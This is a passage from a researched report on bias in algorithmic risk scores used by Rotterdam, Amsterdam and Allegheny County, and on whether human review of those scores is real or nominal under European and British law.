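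After long negotiations, the city gave the model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, which published its analysis with the magazine Wired in 2023. The model was a gradient boosting machine made of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of up to nine questions about a person, such as whether the person is a woman, and the answers lead to a value at the end of a branch. Each new tree was built to correct errors left by the earlier ones. To score a person, the software adds up the values from all the trees and scales the total to between 0 and 1.

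The model used 315 variables, including age, sex, neighbourhood and relationship history. About 20 concerned language. Others recorded caseworkers' impressions, including comments on a person's appearance. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that these impressions also included judgements of how well someone coped with pressure and setbacks.

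The training labels came from past investigations, which officials had marked "fraud" or "no fraud". The fraud label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception. Some investigations were random checks, but others began with anonymous tips, earlier risk scores or campaigns against a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had the fraud label, compared with 21% of those the city checked at random. The data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Yet age was by far the most important variable, and being young raised the score.

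Lighthouse tested the model in two ways. It compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as men and women. It also scored two copies of the data, one with everybody recorded as a man and the other with everybody recorded as a woman. Any difference in scores between the copies must come from the recorded gender.

| Comparison | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and strong Dutch | Changed copies | About 2.2 times as likely to be flagged |
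| Women and men | Changed copies | 1.25 times as likely |
| Parents | Real groups | Over-represented among flags by a factor of almost 1.7 |
| Parents of one child | Changed copies | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 |
| People with and without money problems | Real groups | More than twice as likely |
| Migrant mother and single Dutch man | Changed copies, several variables at once | More than 5 times as likely |

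The two results for parents suggest that having a child had little effect by itself, and that most of the excess came from other things parents tend to share, such as a past relationship. For sex, the methods could give opposite results. In Lighthouse's tests on artificial data that imitated the real records, men were slightly more likely than women to be flagged overall, but changing a person's sex to female still raised the score. A city that only compared flag rates would have missed this effect.

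These tests don't show that the model was wrong more often about migrants or mothers. Lighthouse did not have the fraud labels, so it could compare how often the model flagged each group but not how often those flags were wrong. Some of the invented people may also have had combinations of traits that rarely occur in real life.

But the model was poor enough that any group it singled out had reason to complain. According to internal documents, it was only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks find a problem in 21 cases out of 100, checks guided by the model would find problems in about 32, and the other 68 people would be investigated unnecessarily.

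Rotterdam accepted the findings. It said that it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests, that it had changed the selection of variables four times, and that a model like this could never be entirely free of bias. It agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, but noted that some people born in the Netherlands also have trouble reading and writing. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had gone further, saying that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination based on origin. The city's code included a script to check whether particular groups were over-represented among the high scores, but Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it.

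Removing variables did not solve the problem. Van Schie and colleagues reproduce part of a list that a city alderman published in August 2021. That year the city cut the variables for sex, spoken Dutch, language requirements and health problems. It kept age, number of children and a mother's age when she had her first child, so a model using the remaining variables would still have included one that applies only to mothers.

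Van Schie and colleagues argue that anyone who knew of Dutch welfare policy's long suspicion of single and migrant mothers could have found the bias by reading the list of variables before the city started using the model. Rotterdam should have done this simple check, but it would not have been enough, because the list doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the score. Lighthouse found that Turkish speakers were under-represented among the high scores, which few people reading the list would have guessed.

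### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam is a harder case for both critics and defenders of risk scores, because the city did most of what experts recommend. It began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen new welfare applications. Caseworkers had been reading each application and sending doubtful ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong more than half the time. The city wanted Smart Check to reduce the number of investigations, raise the share that were justified, and show less bias than its caseworkers did.

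Smart Check used 15 variables, including past benefits, assets, income and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate contribution for each variable and adds them up. Staff can therefore see what raised a particular score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks.

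The training labels were less satisfactory. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model learned from 3,400 earlier investigations. Lighthouse Reports found in a separate technical account that officials had labelled over half of the training cases "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

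The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse published these results for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
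| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on precision, because a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to have done nothing wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation, so no adjustment could have made all four measures equal for the two groups.

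Amsterdam chose to equalise the third row, which it called the false positive share (FP / N), because it reasoned that wrongful investigations are a burden every group should bear equally. The choice is defensible, but honest people in a group with a high base rate still face a greater risk of being wrongly flagged than honest people in other groups. In the invented groups above, wrongly flagging 10 people in each group would affect 14% of the honest people in group A and 11% of those in group B.

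By the city's chosen measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few authorities do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

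The developers then reweighted the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 past cases involving non-Western nationals carried the "investigation-worthy" label, compared with 45 of 100 involving Western nationals. The model will learn to treat anything common among the non-Western group as a sign of risk. To prevent this, the developers can count each non-Western case with the label as about 0.88 of a case and each Western one as about 1.17, and adjust the cases without the label in the opposite direction. The weighted share of cases with the label is then 52.5% in both groups. These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions.

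In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The gap in precision grew, as the algebra implied it would. Full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than others, did even worse afterwards, and the city had not checked for that. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the fix could also miss bias against people with certain combinations of traits, so the model might still treat migrant women unfairly even if it treated migrants as a whole fairly.

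The reweighted model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and in 2023 Amsterdam tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, the opposite of its original bias.

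Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse thinks the 0.56 threshold was too low because the model had learned from data in which half the cases were suspect, but a low threshold would not by itself reverse the bias. The reweighting may have corrected for a pattern that had changed by 2023. The reversal may also be partly due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% difference would mean about 26 more women than men wrongly flagged, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 13. The pilot was too small to measure a moderate bias with much confidence, though it could show that the model was not clearly fair.

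Lighthouse says the model fully replaced caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside it. If Lighthouse is right, nobody can say whether the model was more or less biased than the caseworkers would have been in those months.

Amsterdam presented its plan in autumn 2021, and comments from its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running every applicant through an algorithm was disproportionate. No bias test could answer this objection, because every fairness measure described here compares one group with another. A model that wrongly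 investigates 15% of every group would pass all the tests of equal burden.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may be right, but that doesn't address the point about proportion.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. De Koning's team had wanted another 12 months, but conceded that it could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. *Researchworthiness*, the official public description of Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, listed the system as out of use when officials last updated the entry in September 2025. The entry still said that the model treated groups more equally than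 the existing process and judged applications better than staff, although the pilot had not confirmed either claim.

### Race and disability in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool does not use race as a variable, but *The Devil is in the Details*, the audit introduced earlier, found that the tool would label 33% of households with a Black member high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Part of the difference arose because the county gives each household the highest score of any child in it. When the auditors compared children individually, Black and non-Black children had similar scores at most levels. Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children, so family size does not explain the gap.

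Some variables differ by race. A record of juvenile probation appeared in 27% of referrals of Black households and 9% of other referrals. A record of time in the county jail appeared in 65% of referrals of Black households and 40% of others. These records are permanent, so a parent who spent a night in jail 20 years ago cannot remove it.

The audit raised a similar concern about disability. The version of the tool it examined used records of mental health and addiction treatment. With every other variable the same, some people scored up to three points higher if the alleged perpetrator had such a record. Three points can raise a score from 15 to 18, which makes investigation the default if the household has a child under 16. The records come from public services, so the tool counts a condition against parents who rely on public care but usually misses it in parents who pay for private treatment.

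When the auditors retrained the model without the juvenile probation data, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, and dropping the treatment records lowered it only slightly more. The county could have left out these variables with very little loss on its own measure of performance. One explanation for the small drop is that other variables contain much of the same information. Without the probation data, the share of affected households labeled high-risk fell by over 10%, but many kept the label.

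In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that if the county had followed the tool alone, it would have sent 71% of Black children and 51% of white children for investigation, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions with the tool's help, the gap was 9 points. The county then told the researchers that some of the records were faulty and sent corrected data, and they redid the analysis within days.

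| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

These figures come from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). They support the original conclusion that staff made less unequal decisions than the tool would have, but not the first paper's finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it (51.0% against 46.5%). With the corrected data, the tool was slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was better.

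The bottom row assumes that every score of 15 or above leads to an investigation, although the county has never used the score alone to decide. If the threshold were 18, the tool would select 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. The gap in percentage points would be smaller than at 15, but Black children would be 56% more likely than white children to be investigated, up from 36%.

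In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan object that this is purely theoretical, and that the useful comparison is between staff with the tool and staff without it. They studied 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, excluding the reports of abuse that state law requires the county to investigate. Before the tool was introduced, referrals involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The gap then fell by 3.3 percentage points, mostly among high-risk families, for whom investigation had become the default.

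The researchers also found that the gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. The result held when they used the abuse reports, which the tool could not affect, as a comparison group. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after count. The evidence is also stronger because the caseworkers who investigate never see the score. But two of the three researchers helped to design the tool, and the study's error rates still rely on removal as the sign that a child was in danger.

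The reduction of 3.3 points is hard to reconcile with the table, where the gap narrows by only 0.7 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted referrals instead of children and covered a longer period with later versions of the tool. Choices like these seem to influence the results as much as the tool's effect does.

The county commissioned its own evaluations from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince at Stanford University. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the first found that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations but may have widened the gap in accuracy. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, a September 2023 summary of the second, is much more favourable, reporting that the tool and the policies introduced with it closed 32% of the gap in investigations, 92% of the gap in opening cases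 and all of the gap in removals within six months.

Of those results, the summary marks only the one for opening cases as statistically significant. The period after the change also overlapped with the pandemic. The county saw "striking alignment" between its results and other research, including an early draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues that put the reductions at 46% for investigations and 73% for removals. The published paper puts them at about 30% and 48%. The randomised trial by Grimon and Mills also found a smaller racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. The estimates agree on the direction of the effect, but its size in Allegheny remains uncertain.

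So both camps can be right. The tool by itself would treat Black and white families more unequally than staff do, but staff who have the tool may treat them somewhat more equally than they did before. That improvement depends on staff responding to scores in the same way for both groups. If they accepted high scores for Black families and dismissed them for white ones, the tool would make treatment less equal even if its scores were fair. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova looked for that pattern in Allegheny in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and did not find it.

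### "People are biased too"

Defenders of risk scores often reply that the staff whom the scores assist or replace are also biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked the Amsterdam reporters, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) endorses a similar argument about accuracy by the county's ethics reviewers. The full argument about bias is that staff are biased and a model's bias is smaller, or at least easier to fix because somebody has measured it, so using the model is an improvement.

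The claim about staff is well supported. Amsterdam measured bias in its caseworkers. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that, before the tool, Allegheny's screeners were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. They also cite research in Michigan, where reports about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children at the same risk.

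A model is not necessarily less biased than caseworkers. Amsterdam's first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than its caseworkers were. The reweighted model looked better in tests, but the results from live use were inconclusive. In Allegheny, the tool alone does worse than staff, while staff using the tool do about as well as staff alone or better. To support the claim that a model is less biased, a comparison must therefore use the same measure and similar cases, and staff must use the score as they would in practice. Rotterdam had no such comparison during the years it used its model.

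Measuring a bias does not fix it. Developers can retrain a model in an afternoon, while changing the habits of a hundred caseworkers may take years. But Amsterdam's correction to its model worked on old data and failed on new applicants, and the city learned this only because it kept checking. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in algorithms, notes in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Bias in people can also be measured. Amsterdam found its caseworkers' bias with the same test it used on the model, and could have used the result to retrain them.

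A model can do a different kind of harm from a group of equally biased caseworkers because it applies the same pattern to everyone. Caseworkers differ, so a claimant who meets a prejudiced one may get a fairer hearing from the next. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less from one screener to another once screeners had the tool. This is good if the shared pattern is fair, but if it is unfair, the affected families have nobody more sympathetic to turn to. However, an auditor can find a consistent bias more easily than biases that vary between caseworkers.

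The argument also assumes that the city must choose between the old process and the model. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated and added that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and with rules that make claimants report every small change. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A city can also spread the burden of checks evenly by choosing people at random, as Rotterdam did for some of its investigations.

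Where its premises hold, the argument is a good one, and it is a reason not to abandon a model without also addressing bias among staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called Amsterdam's choice "a decision to go back to the analog process", which has its own biases. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

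## What makes human oversight real or nominal

Screeners in Allegheny County made less unequal decisions than their risk-scoring tool would have made alone, which was possible only because they were free to disagree with it. Almost every authority says its staff can override a score, meaning they can make a decision that departs from what it recommends. But some of this oversight is nominal, meaning that human review exists on paper but cannot, or in practice does not, change the result.

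### Five conditions

Oversight of a decision is effective if staff who have good reason to think a score is wrong can act on that belief, and usually do. This requires five things, each of which can fail separately.

1. Authority to depart from the score in either direction. Under risk-based verification, British benefit officers could move a claim into a higher risk band but not a lower one, so they could add checks but never correct a false positive.
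2. Information the model lacks. Suppose a housing officer reviews a flag by rereading the rent and benefit records that produced it. The officer may catch a typing error, but is otherwise repeating the model's calculation by eye. A phone call to the tenant would add something new.
3. A reason for the score. An officer who knows only that a claimant scored 0.83 can't tell whether the cause was a missing payslip or an address that is five years out of date.
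4. Time. An officer with 70 flags and a seven-hour day has six minutes for each, which is too short to ring a school and wait for an answer.
5. No penalty for departing. If a screener sets aside a high score and the child is then hurt, an inquiry will want to know why. If the screener follows the score and the visit frightens a harmless family, hardly anyone will ask.

An official description of a scheme may reveal very little about these conditions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports a workshop on Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on eligibility for benefits. The public register entry for Avola stresses that the caseworker has the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the entry could not show how caseworkers actually work. In the participant's hypothetical example, caseworkers are short of time and have to write a report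 for quality assurance staff justifying each departure from the tool's advice.

Meeting all five conditions makes good overrides possible but doesn't guarantee them. The number of overrides is also a poor guide to their quality. Three hypothetical officers could review the 250 flags from the earlier worked example, of which 100 were right and 150 wrong.

| Officer | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Override rate | Precision of the remaining flags |
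|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 40% |
| Rejects 50 at random | 30 | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| Rejects 50 using local knowledge | 45 | 5 | 20% | 47.5% |

A manager cannot tell from the override rate alone whether an officer is guessing or knows the area. To tell, the authority has to find out what happened in the rejected cases as well as the accepted ones.

### One decision or the whole system

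Even an excellent reviewer sees one case at a time. Someone who handles ten flags a week can notice that a claimant's income record is out of date, but seeing the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam's first model would have required comparing hundreds of cases. Reviewers also never see false negatives, because those cases aren't flagged.

Overseeing the whole system is therefore a separate job that requires different powers. The people who do it compare error rates between groups, choose the threshold and decide whether the authority should use the model at all. Amsterdam carried out this kind of oversight in its pilot and stopped the project as a result. Rotterdam had a script for part of this work but never ran it.

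An audit of the system doesn't help a claimant whose file contains somebody else's debt. Only a person looking at the file can fix that. Good records of overrides help with both audits and individual reviews. If caseworkers keep rejecting flags because of the same obsolete benefit code, whoever maintains the model needs to know.

### The law in December 2026

European and British law mostly regulates how individual decisions are reviewed. A useful test of each rule is whether an officer who approves every flag within seconds would comply with it.

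Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if the person explicitly consents, if a contract requires them, or if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to a benefits office, and the regulation's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example. The preamble also states that such decisions should not concern children.

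Regulators have long rejected the literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, under which the officer's involvement alone would exempt the decision. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score. In 2019 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, similarly advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation.

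A careful officer might approve every flag because every flag was right. How suspicious a run of approvals is depends on the model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. If that share is 95% and the errors are independent, 20 flags in a row will all be correct about 36% of the time, so 20 straight approvals prove little. For 200 flags, the chance is about 1 in 28,500. If the share is 40%, five flags in a row will all be correct only about 1% of the time. An authority that knows its model's precision can therefore tell fairly quickly whether its reviewers are checking the flags.

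In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave more weight to what happens in practice. A woman could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would owe no explanation and the lender would generally be unable to give one.

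The ruling relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, observed that this factual finding made the score a decision. By the same reasoning, a supplier's score could count as a decision if council officers approve every flag it generates. The argument is weaker for a model the council built itself, because the judgment addressed a situation with three parties, but the ordinary test of meaningful involvement still applies.

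A larger difficulty is that a flag often leads to an investigation instead of a refusal. An unannounced home visit may or may not count as a "similarly significant" effect, and a request for an original payslip probably does not. Many of the harms described so far could therefore fall outside Article 22 even if nobody exercised judgement. The Dutch court that ended SyRI relied on the human right to respect for private life.

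In February 2025, the CJEU strengthened people's right to an explanation of automated decisions. Rijo reports that an organisation making such decisions must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and must submit any trade secrecy claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer. This right belongs to the person affected, but a council that has to obtain an explanation for a claimant can also show it to the officer.

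Britain has since moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change, which took effect on 5 February 2026, as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework. An authority may now take significant decisions automatically if it informs the people affected, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request.

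Under this law, the officer who approves everything does not usually make the scheme unlawful. The approvals don't count as meaningful human involvement, so the authority owes claimants those safeguards. The authority can still gain from nominal oversight, because it avoids the safeguards if it describes the approvals as meaningful. When a score uses sensitive data such as health records, as many child protection models do, the Act forbids solely automated significant decisions unless the person explicitly consents or the authority meets stricter legal conditions. Ministers can also define by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful, so the test may change without a new Act.

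The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026) states that a reviewer should assess a decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. Reviewers should also be trained in the system's logic and limits, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. They should apply these criteria to every decision, because spot checks would leave some people's cases unreviewed.

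This list is reasonable, and the officer who approves every flag within seconds clearly fails it. However, it omits workload and penalties for disagreeing. It also calls for reviewers to consider the data the decision was based on, but not information the model lacks. An officer who carefully rereads the model's inputs could meet all the criteria and still catch very few errors. The ICO calls the criteria non-exhaustive, so it could add the missing ones. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in Britain, adds that review should be timely and competent.

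The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use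 to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation published on 24 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. Even then, Article 14 may do little about an officer who approves every flag. A provider could comply by supplying a working reject button and a warning about automation bias, and the officer could ignore both. Enforcement would then depend on whether the authority had chosen, trained and supported the officer properly.

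### Experiments on officials

These laws assume that people can spot a bad score if they have the authority and training. Psychologists have tested a version of this assumption for decades, at first mostly with aircraft and industrial controls. They distinguish omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert, from commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence. For example, a housing officer makes an omission error by overlooking a tenant's mounting arrears because no flag appeared, and a screener makes a commission error by hearing about a bruise but closing the case because the score is low.

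Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in the first experiment, which had 605 people, or in the second, which had 904.

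The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice that fits a stereotype and discount advice that does not. It was about equally strong for algorithmic and human advice. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers suggested that a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

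These results are only partly reassuring. The experiments compared deference to an algorithm with deference to an expert, so they could not rule out that people defer too much to both. Participants also made only one judgment, about an imaginary teacher, without a queue of cases or a manager. The explanation for the civil servants' better result is plausible but untested. If it is right, the effect may weaken as memories of the scandal fade.

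*Just like I thought* tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock predictive policing system, varying whether a recommendation matched the officers' intuitive judgement and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the advice that agreed with them, and explanations had no effect on trust. This suggests that officers might resist a faulty recommendation, but also a correct one that challenged their prejudices, which is a problem for anyone who buys a score to make staff less biased. Explaining a score may also not change how readily staff accept it, but an explanation is still useful because it shows them which fact to check.

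Human reviewers did less well in other experiments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave people a pretrial case file, with or without an algorithmic risk score. By that account, the score did not make decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) summarises the research a little differently, saying that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions but that they are typically wrong to depart from it. The participants in Green and Chen's experiments were laypeople, so the findings may not apply to experienced caseworkers.

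Working conditions seem to explain some of the variation between studies. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that complex tasks and time pressure may increase reliance on a system, while social accountability reduces automation bias. *Computer Says No* (2021) adds that a lighter mental load reduces this bias too, and that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly.

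Requiring staff to justify only their overrides discourages them from disagreeing with the score, but they may become careless if they never have to justify a decision. A solution is to require a short reason for every decision, including agreement with the score. This takes longer, so it works only if the authority also gives each officer fewer cases.

### Green's argument against oversight requirements

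Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised staff discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that such policies make matters worse.

1. The policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees each decision.
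2. People cannot reliably do that job.
3. So the errors and biases that motivated the condition remain.
4. Meanwhile, the condition reassures officials and the public, who accept tools they would otherwise question.
5. When a tool causes harm, its vendor and the agency's leaders can blame the staff who were supposed to catch the error.

Considerable evidence supports the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms effectively. Green cites research on police in London, who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override recommendations to release defendants, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Explanations sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more.

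The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is still too strong. The Dutch experiments did not find the expected deference to algorithms, and Green acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners overrode many errors. In the randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, staff with the score appear to have done better than the score would have done alone. The evidence supports the narrower claim that people often oversee algorithms badly and that an authority should not assume otherwise. Much of Green's argument needs only this narrower claim, because few of the policies require anyone to check whether oversight works.

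The claim about false reassurance rests mainly on how officials defend their tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the COMPAS reoffending score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this defence is contradictory, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in that case the judge's freedom to ignore it isn't enough to justify using it. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then described it as just a "second opinion" when the public objected.

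These examples show that officials use human oversight to defend risk scores, but not that they would have rejected the scores without that defence. Councils under financial pressure had other reasons to buy them and might have done so anyway.

Green's main example of how blame is assigned is the case of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. All three technology companies involved blamed the police work. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

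One case can't show how often this happens, and the detective did investigate badly. But the chief and the vendors had already chosen to deploy a system with that error rate. The five conditions help divide responsibility. It may be fair to blame an officer who had the time, contrary evidence and authority to reject a match. If the officer had none of these, the blame belongs to whoever designed the job. Vendors can also shift blame upwards to their customers, as SCHUFA did when it said that the banks made the decisions.

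Green adds that even perfect oversight of individual decisions would not justify an unjust system, and might make the system harder to oppose. Amsterdam's Participation Council made a similar point when it objected to scoring every applicant, however fairly. This is a good reason not to treat caseworkers' review as a substitute for a public decision about the system, but the review is still worth keeping because claimants with mistakes in their files would be worse off without it.

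### Green's alternative

Green proposes institutional oversight, which requires an agency to justify a tool before using it. The agency must first show in writing that the use does not cross a "red line", such as a violation of human rights that greater accuracy could not fix. It then assesses how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
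|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Staff decide; algorithm assists only if research shows a benefit | Staff decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Algorithm mostly decides | Staff decide; algorithm assists only if research shows a benefit |

If staff are to work with an algorithm, the agency has to test how they perform together, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and plan to monitor the arrangement afterwards. Finally, it has to publish its justification and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example for local authorities to follow, because its departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

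Decisions about child maltreatment need a great deal of discretion, so under this approach even a very good model would only assist staff, and only after tests had shown that it helped. Hardly any of the systems described so far would have met this standard. Amsterdam came closest, because it published its design and ran a costly live pilot. A small council could not afford to do that for every product, so authorities would have to share tests. They would still need to check local working conditions, because a laboratory result may not hold in an office with a heavy caseload.

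### Designing the reviewer's work

The main reply to Green is that poor oversight often results from how employers arrange the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes oversight as an organisational design problem before it is an interface problem. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), based on a study of child welfare caseworkers at work, found that algorithms can support professional discretion if the agency's own processes, including resources, training, laws and policies, fully support them.

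Green accepts that better design could help somewhat, and says how much is an open empirical question, but doubts that it could solve the whole problem. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions. Judging whether a more accurate algorithm has made a mistake is harder than making a prediction.

That objection is convincing when the reviewer has the same information as the model, but much weaker when the reviewer has spoken to the family. A caseworker who knows that the grandmother has moved in does not need to be better at statistics than the model to see that the score doesn't account for her. So of the five conditions, having information the model lacks probably matters most to whether a review is worth paying for. If an authority cannot give its reviewers such information, it should rely on tests of the whole system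 and an effective right of appeal, and stop presenting the reviewer as a safeguard.

Oversight may improve if staff record a preliminary decision before they see the score. Green cites experiments in which similar prompts improved how people worked with algorithms. If a screener has written that a report sounds serious and the score is low, they have to confront the disagreement. The authority also gets a record of what staff would have decided without the model, which few authorities have. This takes a few minutes per case, and some staff will learn to write something vague and decide after they see the score.

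## Benefit checks in Britain: rules that stopped staff correcting a score

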